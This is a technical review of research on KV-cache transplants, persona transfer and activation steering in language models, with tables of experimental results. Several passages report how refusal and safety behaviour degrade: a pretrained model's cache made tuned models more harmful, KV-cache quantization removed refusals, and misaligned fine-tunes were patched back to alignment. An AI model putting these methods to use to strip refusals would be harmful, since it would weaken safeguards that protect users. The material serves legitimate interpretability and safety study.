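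The cache doesn't always transfer the source model's habits. Qwen3-30B-A3B begins its answers with lengthy reasoning, so it scored 0% on a test that allowed only eight tokens of output. An updated version without that habit used the original model's cache and returned the right value 80% of the time with 512 tokens of context. It processed the end of the prompt with its own weights, which may have been enough to preserve its own way of starting an answer. With 32,000 tokens of context, it scored 13% using the original model's cache and 55% using its own.

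Accuracy on ordinary questions can show only part of such changes, or none of them. When an updated version of Flash reused the older version's cache, its score fell from 61.7 to 54.7 on one set of questions that require combining several documents and from 69.3 to 66.3 on another, but did not fall on a third. Tao and colleagues also found cases in which both runs began with the same word but then gave different answers or stopped at different points.

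### Safety behavior in a borrowed cache

If emergent misalignment depends on the fine-tuned model's cache, the original model's cache should suppress it. As Loos and Eberle describe, *The Piggyback Hypothesis of Generalization* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving misaligned fine-tunes the original model's keys and values for everything before the user's question. This restored aligned behavior. The same patch made a model that had learned to give terse answers write long ones again. "Piggyback" refers to the way unwanted behavior spreads to unrelated questions through the tokens all conversations share. Keeping the keys and values of template tokens close to the original model's during training reduced this spread.

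The patch removes everything the fine-tuned model stored at those positions, wanted or not. In *To Cache or Not to Cache* (2026), Lin, Liu and colleagues gave instruction-tuned models the caches of the pretrained models they came from. According to Loos and Eberle's summary, most became more harmful, and reusing the values had a larger effect than reusing the keys. Instruction tuning usually includes training to refuse dangerous requests. If the tuned model stores part of its tendency to refuse in the cache while it processes the prompt, the pretrained model's cache lacks that part.

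Loos and Eberle's refusal tests are consistent with this but do not measure it directly. They trained models to refuse harmless requests, a simple convention that may be easier to transfer than a judgment about which requests are dangerous. Their main experiments also changed the weights only slightly. The learning-rate results suggest that a model with more extensive safety training might keep refusing when using another model's cache, but the extent would have to be tested for each pair of models.

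Refusals can disappear even when a model uses its own cache, if the software stores the entries with too few bits. In *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou tested 11 models with 3.8 to 72 billion parameters on 1,894 prompts, compressing the keys and values but not the weights. Mistral-7B lost 15.2% of its refusals, while its perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts ordinary text, got only 3% worse. The number of bits at which refusals began to fail differed widely between model families, so a setting that preserves refusals in one model may not do so in another.

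## A persona transplanted through keys and values

Loos and Eberle moved habits between models with different weights, whereas Sun and colleagues moved a persona between runs of a single model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with different system prompts. Sun and colleagues copied the keys and values from a run as Priya, the anxious bootcamp graduate, into a run as the terse Nurse Reyes. They tried the cache because steering the residual stream seemed to fail, with the effect of each intervention disappearing by the next token.

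### What the reset ratio measures

Sun and colleagues attribute the reset to a restoring force, but fresh computation at the next token would look much the same, and the sizes of the pushes allow a rough check. Let $b_t$ be the current-token residual at the layer of the push, before the push, and let $u_t$ be the push itself. The change they measured is

$$r_t = b_{t+1} - (b_t + u_t) = -u_t + (b_{t+1} - b_t)$$

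The reset ratio is the length of $r_t$ divided by the length of the push, $u_t$. If the ordinary difference between neighboring tokens, $b_{t+1} - b_t$, has length $d$ and is perpendicular to the push, the ratio is $\sqrt{1 + d^2/\lVert u_t\rVert^2}$.

The weakest push, at layer 28, measured 4.0 units and had a ratio of 1.64, which gives $d \approx 5.2$. With the same $d$, the ratios for the two stronger pushes at that layer (17.8 and 35.5 units) should be 1.04 and 1.01, and the observed ratios were 1.00 and 0.98. As expected, the change also pointed more directly away from Priya after strong pushes (a cosine of $-0.90$ to $-0.93$) than after the weak one ($-0.40$).

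The result at layer 28 necessarily follows from the architecture, because the controller read and pushed at the same place. Steering can spread to higher layers and later tokens, as *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025) describes, but it cannot travel back down to the layer where the push was applied. It can affect that layer at later tokens only by changing the emitted words.

A strong push in the early and middle layers, which Sun and colleagues didn't test, would also give a ratio of about 1 at the pushed layer. A more informative test would push at layer 14, read at layer 28, and compare the result with an unpushed run on the same words.

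Their own control is also evidence against a restoring force. They stopped the model from attending to any of the words it had generated, so that no altered entry could reach the next token. The text became incoherent, but the ratio was still 1.00.

Models do sometimes resist steering, but that resistance looks quite different from the effect described here. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) steered models toward an unrelated topic at every generated token. Llama-3.3-70B sometimes broke off with a phrase like "wait, that's not right" and gave a better answer while the steering continued. This happened in 3.8% of trials, compared with less than 1% for Llama-3.1-8B. Switching off 26 features linked to self-correction lowered the 70B model's rate to 2.8%. Much of the effect comes from the off-topic words themselves, since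 an unsteered model given an off-topic opening corrected itself even more often. The reset ratio, by contrast, was close to 1 at nearly every token, and it was measured in a model that rarely corrects itself.

A push can also change the reply without leaving a trace in the next token's vector at that layer. In Sun and colleagues' side experiment, a constant push of 23.7 units produced Priya's manner, while the controller's larger average push of 35.5 units mostly left the nurse persona in place. The two tests also differed in the direction of the push, how tokens were chosen and the length of text examined, so the reason for the different results is unclear.

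Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, steered only the last prompt token, or five tokens starting there. Across four models and five tasks, this often kept much of the effect of steering every token. It even influenced the format of a final answer that came after reasoning. They do not establish whether the effect persists through the altered activations or through the words already written.

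### Priya's cache in the nurse's run

For the transplants, Sun and colleagues let the model answer the sourdough question as Priya and saved the cache at every step. They then asked the same question with the nurse's system prompt. After each step, they overwrote the nurse's cache with Priya's from the same step, either in all layers or in a band of layers. They also tried blending the two caches, and shuffling or shifting the positions in the nurse's cache without using Priya's. They generated ten replies of at most 50 tokens for each condition.

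They counted 19 phrases typical of Priya, such as "bootcamp", "um", "oh no" and "I'm so sorry", and 15 typical of the nurse. Word variety is the number of different words divided by the total number of words, so it falls when words repeat.

| Edit to the nurse's cache | Priya markers per 100 words | Nurse markers per 100 words | Word variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| all layers replaced | 24.8 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
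| layers 1–8 replaced | 0.3 | 12.4 | 0.85 |
| layers 9–20 replaced | 15.5 | 1.8 | 0.77 |
| layers 21–31 replaced | 10.5 | 2.4 | 0.39 |
| layers 9–12 replaced | 0.5 | 7.8 | 0.88 |
| layers 13–16 replaced | 5.6 | 3.3 | 0.84 |
| layers 17–20 replaced | 6.2 | 12.1 | 0.77 |
| layers 9–20, 25% Priya | 0.6 | 9.3 | 0.85 |
| layers 9–20, 50% Priya | 3.2 | 3.4 | 0.81 |
| positions shuffled | 0.3 | 10.2 | 0.88 |
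| positions shifted by 1, 3 or 5 | 0.0–0.3 | 6.6–10.4 | 0.84–0.86 |

The nurse's word list includes "starter" and "dead", which fit any answer to this question, so its column partly measures whether the reply stays on topic.

Replacing layers 9 to 20 came closest to Priya. In five unedited replies with Priya's own prompt, the first 40 words had 17.5 markers per 100 words and a variety of 0.85. In three longer replies with layers 9 to 20 replaced, the first 40 words had 16.7 markers per 100 words and a variety of 0.75.

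Replacing the keys and values at all layers produced more of Priya's phrases than Priya herself uses, probably because of repetition. One reply repeated "three months", a phrase on the marker list, three times in a row. That is three markers in six words, or 50 per 100 words.

Full replacement may cause the repetition by cutting off the model's access to its own reply. Soon after the model writes a word, the replacement overwrites that word's cache entries with those from the same step of Priya's recorded answer. The model can attend to its latest word and Priya's answer so far, but not to the rest of its own sentence. This can't explain the result for the late layers, where variety was lowest even though layers 1 to 20 still held the model's own words.

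### Why the middle layers matter most

Overwriting the cached entries in layers 1 to 8 after prefill leaves the nurse's entries in all the higher layers unchanged, so a new token attends to Priya's entries in eight layers and the nurse's in the rest. The transplant's failure in layers 1 to 8 therefore doesn't show that early layers are unimportant for personas.

Poonia and Jain (2025), in *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching*, found a pattern consistent with this result. In Llama 3.2 1B, which has 16 layers, early MLPs turned the word naming the persona into a richer representation, which attention in layers 9 to 11 then used. The comparison with Priya is loose because their personas were short labels such as "good student" and they measured small changes in multiple-choice answers.

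Closer evidence comes from Llama-3.1-8B, the model Sun and colleagues used. In *Steering at the Source*, Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) tracked the residual stream direction that separates a persona from a neutral assistant. The direction turned sharply at attention layer 14 and then stayed nearly constant. Three heads in that layer contributed most for all six personas, which ranged from "evil" to "humorous". Layer 14 is in the middle third of the model, where the value edits in *Knowledge Packs* also had most of their effect.

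However, a persona doesn't seem to pass through a single layer. Replacing layers 13 to 16, which include layer 14, gave about a third as many markers as replacing layers 9 to 20. Replacing the three smaller bands separately gave a total of 12.3 markers, compared with 15.5 when they were replaced together. With ten short replies per condition, that difference could be noise.

Blending had a less than proportional effect. If markers rose in a straight line from zero to 15.5, a cache with 25% of Priya's entries would give 3.9 and one with 50% would give 7.8, but the actual figures were 0.6 and 3.2. Sun and colleagues do not explain the shape of the curve. The average of two keys may match a query less well than either key does, so Priya's influence need not be proportional to her share of the entries.

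### Shuffling may change nothing

The shuffled and shifted caches contained only the nurse's entries, so they held nothing of Priya to transfer. Sun and colleagues nevertheless interpret both as failing to transfer the persona.

The edits may not have changed the computation. In *PackKV*, Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2025) prove that rearranging cached keys and values together leaves the attention output unchanged during decoding. Attention adds up the same terms in any order, and the stored keys preserve word order because they already include their rotation, as *WUSH-KV* (2026) describes. Jiang and colleagues also shuffled real caches at random during decoding, and the results on a question-answering test did not change.

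Sun and colleagues don't state whether they moved each key together with its value, but the fluent, on-topic replies suggest that they did. A more useful control would transplant Priya's middle layers and then move the keys but not the values. If the persona disappeared, that would show that it depends on which value is paired with which key.

### Similar activations, different text

Sun and colleagues also measured how far the transplants moved the model internally. One measure is the cosine similarity of the cached values to those from Priya's unedited run, minus their similarity to those from the nurse's. It was 0.91, 0.89 and 0.84 in the early, middle and late bands when each was replaced. These scores are high by construction, because the values copied in are Priya's. They confirm that the copying worked, and in the early band it worked without any visible effect on the text.

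The other measure looks at the current-token residual at layer 28, which nobody set directly. From earlier work on 30 personas, Sun and colleagues had ten directions that distinguish them, along with an average position for each persona. If $\tilde h$ is the residual's position in this ten-dimensional space, and $c_N$ and $c_P$ are the averages for the nurse and Priya, the shift is

$$G = \lVert \tilde h - c_N \rVert - \lVert \tilde h - c_P \rVert$$

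The two averages are 7.2 units apart, so $G$ runs from $-7.2$ at the nurse's average to 7.2 at Priya's. $G$ was 3.96 with all layers replaced, 3.83 with the middle layers replaced and 4.09 with the late layers replaced. By this measure the three conditions were almost equally close to Priya, but their word variety was 0.65, 0.77 and 0.39 respectively. Replacing the early layers left the residual on the nurse's side, with $G$ at $-1.38$.

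The measure uses only ten of the residual's 4,096 dimensions, selected to tell personas apart, which helps explain the mismatch. Two vectors can agree on those ten and differ in everything that determines whether the next word repeats the last one. Reaching the right region of persona space therefore doesn't guarantee a reply in character. Copying the right entries into the cache doesn't guarantee one either, because the result also depends on which layers receive them and whether the rest of the computation can use them.

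### The same words in both runs

The transplanted cache contains entries for both Priya's system prompt and recorded answer. The shift at layer 28 might therefore come entirely from the entries for words in the answer, such as "um" and "oh no", regardless of the persona the prompt describes.

To test this, Sun and colleagues ran the nurse and Priya in parallel on the same sequence of words. At each step they copied the keys and values from Priya's run into the nurse's run. Both runs now processed the same words, so the copied entries differed from the nurse's own only because of the system prompt.

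| Layers replaced | Shift $G$, original transplant | Shift $G$, shared words | Priya markers, original | Priya markers, shared words | Word variety, shared words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–8 | $-1.38$ | $-1.09$ | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.82 |
| 9–20 | 3.83 | 3.60 | 15.5 | 10.7 | 0.60 |
| 21–31 | 4.09 | 2.42 | 10.3 | 9.2 | 0.38 |
| all | 3.96 | 2.83 | 21.8 | 3.3 | 0.57 |

The marker counts here differ slightly from the first table because they use a stricter match, which ignores short markers inside longer words.

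The shift toward Priya persisted, so differences between the two runs' words can't fully explain it. It hardly changed in the middle layers. With all layers replaced, about 70% of the shift remained but only 15% of the markers did, so the recorded answer may have supplied most of Priya's phrases in that condition.

The control doesn't remove every influence of the words. The model generated the shared sequence during the intervention, and when the middle layers were replaced, the sequence contained many of Priya's phrases. Those phrases could move the layer 28 vector toward Priya even in an unedited run. Running the nurse's prompt on the same words without any replacement would show how much of the shift the words cause.

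The last row of the table is also puzzling. The cache and the latest token together determine what a transformer predicts, so a complete swap should have turned the nurse's run into an ordinary run as Priya, with roughly 17 markers per 100 words and a variety of about 0.85. The actual values of 3.3 and 0.57 suggest that the swap was incomplete or misaligned. It may have covered only the newly generated tokens, leaving the nurse's system prompt in place, or the two prompts may have different lengths, which would put the copied keys at the wrong distance from the new token. Either problem would make the control a weaker test of what a full cache can do.

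### Measuring a persona

All the transplant results come from one model, one pair of personas and one question about sourdough. Sun and colleagues chose a pair that was unusually far apart, 7.2 units compared with a typical distance of about 3, to make effects easier to see. Subtler personas might depend on other layers.

A more serious problem with choosing Priya is that many of the markers are hesitations and apologies, which can also appear in a damaged model's output. Sun and colleagues acknowledge this and don't claim to have shown control of the persona's behavior. They tried to design a second test with a fluent, distinctive persona, but abandoned it before collecting any ratings because simple features such as length still revealed the right answer.

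Izawa and colleagues used a language model to score each reply separately for persona and coherence, and checked its scores against human ratings. A similar evaluation could show whether the middle-layer transplants sound like Priya or only like someone who hesitates a lot. It should include questions on which the personas would give different advice, since a change in advice is harder to mistake for a change in fluency.

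The experiments also don't show how long a single cache edit lasts, because Sun and colleagues overwrote the cache at every step. With the middle layers replaced this way, Priya's markers continued over 150 tokens at nearly the rate of an unedited Priya. The constant push at layer 28 also continued throughout the reply. To compare the two methods fairly, an experimenter could replace the system prompt's entries once, after prefill, and then let the model write without further edits.

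Beckmann and Butlin made a one-time edit of this kind in a small experiment on Qwen 3 32B. They started from a conversation that had gradually led the model into a persona that claims to be conscious. They then shifted the conversation's cached entries toward the ordinary assistant in layers 32 to 47, only at the tokens of the model's earlier replies, and left the text unchanged. When asked who it was, the model called itself a "ghost in the machine" in all ten samples without the edit and a "language model" in all ten with it.

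They asked 12 other questions ten times each, on topics such as experience and AI safety. A language model rated from 0 to 9 how strongly each answer expressed the persona, and the average fell from 5.5 to 2.1. This is better evidence that cached entries sustain a persona than a count of hesitations is, although Beckmann and Butlin call it preliminary. Their edit returned the model to the role it was trained for, which may be much easier than turning a nurse into Priya.

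## Two residual stream edits that do carry forward

An edit to the current-token residual can influence later tokens after the edit has ended if it changes keys or values that those tokens use. Huang and Liu traced a small example in *When Every Choice Is Correct*, a study of how models choose between equally valid answers. They asked Qwen3-4B to pick an integer from 1 to 30, and it answered 17, which it writes as two tokens, "1" and "7".

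Just before the answer began, they raised the activation of one neuron in the MLP of layer 29 from about $-9.9$ to $-8.0$. They stopped editing before the model processed the "1". The edited model also wrote "1" but then wrote "5".

### From one neuron to the second digit

Both runs contain the same text up to and including the "1", so only the cache can carry the difference. The model has 36 layers, numbered from 0 to 35. The edit can change only the cache entries of layers 30 to 35 at the position just before the answer, and all other entries were identical in the saved caches.

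Huang and Liu measured how strongly the model preferred one second digit to the other, once it had processed the "1":

$$m = \log P(7) - \log P(5)$$

The margin was $+0.390$ in the unedited run, which made 7 about one and a half times as likely as 5. In the edited run it was $-0.030$, which made 5 slightly more likely. They then swapped cache entries between the two runs at only the position just before the answer and let the model finish.

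| Layers swapped | Unedited run, with entries from the edited run | Edited run, with entries from the unedited run |
|---|---|---|
| none | $+0.390$, answer 17 | $-0.030$, answer 15 |
| 32 and 33 | $+0.104$, answer 17 | $+0.257$, answer 17 |
| 30 to 35 | $-0.030$, answer 15 | $+0.390$, answer 17 |

Swapping all six layers has to reproduce the other run exactly, because nothing else differs between the two. Swapping only layers 32 and 33, in either direction, moved the margin by about 68% of the difference between the runs. Within those layers, swapping only the values moved it by about 54% of the difference, and swapping only the keys moved it by about 14%. The edit therefore acted mostly by changing what the next token received from that position, and less by changing how strongly the next token attended to it.

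Restoring 17 is much easier than transferring 15. The two runs are 0.420 apart, but the edited run is only 0.030 below zero, so a swap that undoes just over 7% of the difference restores 17. Changing the unedited run's answer to 15 requires a swap that carries over about 93% of the difference. All three neighboring pairs of layers restored 17, and none transferred 15. By this arithmetic, even the keys of layers 32 and 33 should be enough to restore 17. An experimenter who counted only changed answers would conclude that every pair is decisive or that none is, depending on the direction of the swap.

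The same problem affects the search for the attention heads that read the altered values. In the edited run, Huang and Liu replaced the output of head 26 in layer 33 with its output under the original values in layers 32 and 33. This raised the margin by 0.153 and changed the answer back to 17. Replacing the outputs of the other 31 heads in that layer instead raised the margin by only 0.034 but also restored 17.

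Head 26 and the other heads made almost the same immediate contribution to the margin, 0.022 and 0.023. The difference in their total effects arose afterwards, in the last two layers. When the experimenters held those layers' MLP outputs fixed, the gap shrank from 0.119 to 0.0025. The effect of a cached value therefore depends partly on what later MLPs do with the information a head retrieves.

### A prompt chosen for a near tie

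Huang and Liu measured 199 conditions across 18 prompts and chose this prompt because it had the only condition that changed the most likely answer. Its unedited margin between 17 and 15 was 0.390. The median margin across the 18 prompts was about 19.8, so an edit of this size would usually have no visible effect.

With another wording of the request and a dose 5% larger, the edit lowered the margin between the second digits from 10.93 to 10.57. This change was nearly as large as the one in the chosen prompt, but the answer stayed at 17. Only one of 12 new wordings met the conditions for the test, mainly because most of the others didn't produce 17 to begin with. In that one, the margin fell from 5.85 to 5.44, and the answer again didn't change. The experiment is good evidence that a brief edit can persist through the cache, but it can't show how often such an edit changes an answer.

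A second pair of edits to the same model shows the difference between controlling one word and changing what follows it. Both edits made the first digit a 2. One changed a neuron in the last layer's MLP, after the model had computed all its keys and values, and the answer became 24. This edit left the cache unchanged, so the 4 is simply what the model writes after a 2. The other edit changed a neuron in layer 28, and the answer became 27. This edit also changed the cache, which led to a different digit after the same 2. With another wording, the answers were 23 and 27. The layer 28 edit was very large, more than twice the length of that MLP's entire output.

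These neurons are convenient places to intervene, but they may carry little of what normally sets the model's preference. Huang and Liu tested this with pairs of conversations that differed in an earlier number. They scored how close an edit brought the model's choices to those of the other conversation, with 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no progress. Copying the single neuron's activation at the decision scored about 0.001, while copying the cached keys and values of the earlier number scored 0.75 and 0.90. The scores are not directly comparable, because the tests used different prompts and only the cache test fixed the first digit, but the difference is very large.

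### A hidden state that the model updates

The neuron edit shows that influence can last, but not that the altered entries have a definite meaning in the layers that use them. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) set a harder test in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* If an edit changes a state the model is tracking, the model should apply its next step to the new state.

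Qwen2.5-Coder-7B was fine-tuned to follow a list of moves and write down the state after each one. Each state has two visible bits and one hidden bit. Each move flips one of the visible bits, so their values depend only on how often each move occurs. The hidden bit also depends on the order of the moves.

The rules for the hidden bit come from one of two eight-element mathematical groups, D8 (the symmetries of a square) or Q8 (the quaternion group). The move called T flips the second visible bit, so doing it twice restores the visible bits. In D8, T acts like a reflection, so doing it twice also restores the hidden bit, whereas in Q8 doing it twice flips the hidden bit, and it takes four Ts to return to the start.

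Suppose the model starts with all bits at 0 and both moves are T. After the first move, an experimenter flips the hidden bit inside the model but leaves the written state unchanged. If the model applies the second T to the edited state, its answer will be the one in the last column of the table.

| Group | Hidden bit after T and T | Hidden bit if an edit flips it between the moves |
|---|---|---|
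| D8 | 0 | 1 |
| Q8 | 1 | 0 |

Shih and colleagues took the difference between the average activations for the two hidden values and kept only the part that lies along a set of 16 directions. They added this to the residual stream entering layer 12, at the token that states the hidden bit. The edit can therefore change that token's keys and values in layers 12 to 27, the upper 16 of the model's 28 layers. The model writes the next visible bits before the next hidden bit, so the edit can affect that hidden bit only through attention to those keys and values.

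| Result follows the edited state | Q8 | D8 |
|---|---|---|
| next hidden bit, correct trace supplied | 80% | 91% |
| next hidden bit, model writes the trace | 66% | 90% |
| final answer, model writes the trace | 72% | 85% |

With a correct trace, edits in 16 random directions produced the edited state's result only about 2% of the time. The edit worked only in the model trained to write intermediate states, while the original model and a version trained only on final answers performed at chance. In Mistral-7B, which had the same training, the next hidden bit followed the edited state 93% of the time in Q8 and 94% in D8.

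When the experimenters kept the edited state but changed the next move, the prediction usually changed as the rule requires, so a simple push toward one of the two hidden values would not explain these results. They also copied in an activation from another trace, where the next hidden bit was the opposite of the one the current move should give. The model's prediction matched the current move 80% of the time in Q8 and 90% in D8, and otherwise matched the other trace's continuation.

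The tests don't rule out a model that works out the original answer and then inverts it. Such a model would also pass, because in both groups flipping the hidden bit before a move flips it afterwards, whatever the move is. A better test would edit a state where the new value leads to less predictable results.

Blocking attention shows where the model reads the edited state. In Q8, preventing the position that predicts the next hidden bit from attending to the edited token in layer 22 removed 94% of the effect. Restoring this connection brought the effect back, and blocking attention to the visible bits instead left it nearly intact. In D8, the same connection accounted for only 24% of the effect. Blocking it together with three others, one of which carries the next move, removed 69%. The stored bit is similarly compact in both cases, with one direction enough to change it in Q8 and two in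 D8, but the model reads it through more connections in D8.

### How long the edited state lasts

When the model wrote its own trace, the change lasted beyond the next step. In D8, each of the following three states agreed with the edited version about 86% of the time. In Q8, they agreed 70% to 73% of the time, where chance is 50%. These rates cover only traces that were correct up to the edited token, which made up 77% of traces in D8 and 46% in Q8.

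Much of this persistence may come from the text the model writes. Once it has written the wrong hidden bit, every later token can attend to that bit, and the model was trained to compute each state from the one written before. The altered cache entries therefore need to influence only one step, after which the trace can carry the error forward. Copying the altered trace into an unedited run would show how much the original edit still contributes to the final answer. The 17-to-15 experiment doesn't have this ambiguity, because the word between the edit and its effect is the same in both runs.

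### Restoring the natural activation

Steering can change a model's answer without writing a state that the model then uses. Shih and colleagues also tested function vectors, a common kind of steering vector. To build one, a researcher gives the model prompts with examples of a task, such as English words with their Spanish translations. The vector is the average output of a few attention heads at the last token of these prompts. Adding it to a prompt without useful examples can make the model perform the task.

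The experimenters used prompts containing ten examples with shuffled answers, so that "dog" might appear with the Spanish word for "cat", and paired each with a matching prompt that had the right answers. They tried to restore the correct behavior by editing the residual stream only at the last prompt token. Qwen2.5-7B had to put verbs into the past tense, with the edit after layer 7, and Llama-3.1-8B had to translate into Spanish, with the edit after layer 8. Each score in the table is the gain in the right answer's margin over a wrong answer, relative to the gain in the first row.

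| Change at the last prompt token | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| activations from the correct prompt, in that layer and all later ones | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| activation from the correct prompt, in that layer only | 0.014 | $-0.015$ |
| function vector, usual strength | 0.54 | 0.82 |
| function vector, scaled to the natural difference | 0.007 | 0.017 |

The change in the first row includes the last layer, so it directly sets the probabilities of the answer's first token. Restoring the natural activation in a single layer had almost no effect. The function vector worked only when its size was far outside the normal range: 77 times the typical difference between the two prompts in Qwen and 26 times in Llama.

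A likely reason the restoration failed is that the later layers still attended to the shuffled examples, whose keys and values the patch left unchanged in the cache. The heads used to build the function vectors are in layers 16 to 18 in Qwen and layer 13 in Llama, well above the restored layers. If these heads normally move task information from the examples to the last token, the last token had little of that information at layer 7 or 8, even in the correct prompt. That would also explain why the natural difference was so small.

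In an older experiment, Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, copied the last token's activation from a prompt with examples into one without any, at whichever intermediate layer worked best. Across seven models with 2.8 to 30 billion parameters, this preserved about 80% to 90% of the accuracy that the examples gave, compared with 10% to 20% without the copied activation.

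The patch also worked when the prompt contained examples of a different task. When the examples asked for the last item of a list and the patched activation came from prompts that asked for the first, the model gave the first item 78% of the time. The rates for two other pairs of tasks were 77% and 95%. So a single activation at the right layer can outweigh conflicting entries in the cache. However, all the answers were one token long, so the experiment didn't test whether the effect lasts beyond that token.

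Longer answers give mixed results. In *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025) patched the token just before the answer in Gemma 3 models. The patch could support answers of several words, but its influence faded when the answer consisted of separate subtasks. On two of 14 simple tasks, both involving counting, it recovered less than half of the normal accuracy, even when the activations came from prompts with 32 examples. A probe could identify the task from tokens throughout the prompt, but only a few of these tokens had activations that could transfer the task.

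Some tasks need edits at more than one position. In *Distributed Rule Vectors is A Key Mechanism*, Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2024) had LLaMA-7B sort strings of letters by length, a task a model can't learn from a single example. Accuracy with normal examples was 78%. Patching the last token into a prompt with uninformative examples gave 57% to 61%, not much better than guessing. Patching the answer tokens of the examples gave 66%, so part of the information was on earlier tokens, though patching them still left accuracy well below 78%.

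Shih and colleagues compared both kinds of edit in the Q8 task. A function vector built for the task produced the wanted hidden bit 64% of the time, compared with 80% for the state edit. However, only 6% to 13% of the vector's squared length lay in the 16 directions that held the state. The vector may still have changed the state indirectly, in later layers, but we can't tell from the similar success rates alone.

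They found no sign of this in the word tasks. When they added a function vector and then subtracted it at a higher layer, the steering effect disappeared unless they waited until about layers 22 to 24 in Qwen or 18 to 25 in Llama. If the layers in between had turned the vector into a separate task state, the effect should have survived an earlier subtraction. All of these tests used settings chosen because steering worked well there, and the comparison in the table covers only one task and one layer per model.

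### Steering that arrives but has little effect

Steering can fail even when the edit reaches the cache. *When Steering Fails in Latent Reasoning* (Huang and Qi, 2026) studies models that do part of their reasoning without words. These models use a method called COCONUT, which feeds the final vector of one step into the next step as input instead of choosing a word. The researchers call these vectors continuous thoughts.

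An edit to a continuous thought can spread in more ways than an edit to an ordinary token. It can change the thought's own keys and values, but it can also change the vector that becomes the next thought's input, and therefore the next thought's keys and values in every layer.

Huang and Qi trained two versions of Llama-3.1-8B on the same reasoning data, one that writes out its reasoning and one that uses five continuous thoughts. They steered both at layer 16 toward a different sentiment, political position or truth judgment. The table shows results at the strongest positive steering. The margin is the total probability of words for the target stance minus the total probability of words for the original stance.

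| | Written reasoning | Continuous thoughts |
|---|---|---|
| movement of the activation (politics), in standard deviations | 11.9 | 13.4 |
| change in margin, sentiment | 5.20 points | 0.15 points |
| change in margin, politics | 2.10 points | 0.02 points |
| change in margin, truthfulness | 1.50 points | 0.07 points |

The activations moved slightly further in the model with continuous thoughts, but the probabilities changed only 1% to 5% as much. Probes could still read the stance from the thoughts, with scores between 0.84 and 1.00, where 0.5 is chance. The contrast was smaller in Llama-2-7B, where steering the thoughts changed the truth judgment in 36% of answers, compared with 56% for written reasoning.

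Huang and Qi suggest that effects get lost at the switch from continuous thoughts to words. Their evidence is that the model's word probabilities change 15 to 24 times as much at the switch as between thoughts, while the corresponding ratio for written reasoning is only slightly above 1. This is weak evidence for a loss. Training doesn't require a continuous thought to predict a word, so the probabilities computed from it should differ from those at the first real word anyway.

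A simpler explanation is that the model makes little use of the continuous thoughts. In *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) swapped them between unrelated multiple-choice questions, and Llama 3 8B's accuracy stayed at about 61%. Swapping written reasoning instead lowered its accuracy from 62.8% to 43.4%. Across four models, swapping continuous thoughts changed 8% to 23% of the answers, while swapping written reasoning changed 53% to 75%.

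Both groups trained their models on logic problems and tested steering or swapping on other material. The thoughts may matter more for the kind of problem the models learned to solve with them. The versions with and without written reasoning also have different weights, so the form of the reasoning may not be the only cause.

### Checks for a failed edit

Steering can therefore fail for several reasons, only one of which is that the behavior is stored in cache entries the edit cannot reach. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that an edit persists only if it can affect keys or values that later steps read. But the continuous thoughts meet that condition and still have little influence.

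Later layers can also undo an edit. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) tried to correct a model that missed hazards even though its activations represented them. At high strength, the most successful method still left 76% of the missed cases uncorrected. The paper points out that information can bypass any single layer, so later layers may absorb or overwrite a change made at one layer.

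Sometimes the steering vector itself is unsuitable. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026), the most common failure, accounting for 30% to 90% of cases depending on the model family, occurred on prompts whose activations pointed away from the steering direction. The paper interprets this as a sign that the model didn't represent the concept on those prompts. Another 10% to 27% of failures occurred where the network was highly sensitive to small disturbances.

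Timing can matter too. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) found a readable signal of errors in medical answers, but steering along it didn't prevent them. The errors developed during the reasoning, so a signal read from the finished response came too late to guide an earlier edit. Steering did change refusal in the same study, which makes a general fault in the method less likely.

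These explanations predict different results in the following checks:

| Possible reason for the failure | Check |
|---|---|
| The edit is too small, or far outside the normal range | Compare the movement it causes with natural differences between prompts |
| The vector doesn't fit the behavior or the prompt | Measure whether the prompt's activation points toward or away from it, and steer a behavior that is known to respond |
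| Later layers undo the change | Compare the edited position's residual stream, keys and values with those of an unedited run, several layers higher |
| The model makes little use of the edited tokens | Swap these tokens' keys and values with those from an unrelated prompt |
| Other cached entries maintain the behavior | Keep the text fixed and replace the entries that the edit can't reach |
| The edit works, but the answer was not close to changing | Measure the margin between the answers as well as the answer itself |

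For an edit meant to last, the experimenter should make these measurements at a later token, after the editing has stopped.

A swap that doesn't change the behavior doesn't prove that the model ignores the swapped tokens, because other tokens may hold the same information, as they did for the decisions of Li's agents. An experimenter can test for this by also replacing the cache entries of all later tokens in the prompt. If the behavior changes only when both sets change, the later tokens probably held a copy.

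## Writing steering vectors into the cache

Activation steering during prefill already writes to the cache, at every steered token and in the layers above the edit. Steering a whole prompt therefore alters far more entries than steering only its last token.

One can also add a vector directly to the cached entries. This edit can reach any layer and any earlier token, including the tokens in Nurse Reyes's system prompt, and it can take effect without being repeated at each step.

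### How much steering each position tolerates

The choice of which tokens to steer greatly affects how strongly someone can steer a model before its text becomes incoherent. In *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) steered two models toward concepts such as C++ syntax or HTML attributes. Each steering vector was a difference of means, and replies were at most 32 tokens long. For each choice of tokens, they looked for the smallest strength at which most replies began to turn into nonsense.

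| Steered tokens | Gemma-2B-IT | LLaMA2-7B-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| all prompt tokens | 5 | 5 |
| last prompt token | 50 | 80 |
| all generated tokens | 50 | 80 |
| all tokens | 3 | 3 |

The damage does not appear to depend only on the number of altered cache entries. Steering the generated tokens alters the entries of up to 32 tokens, and the models tolerated this as well as they tolerated steering a single token. Steering the generated tokens in addition to the prompt lowered the limit only from 5 to 3.

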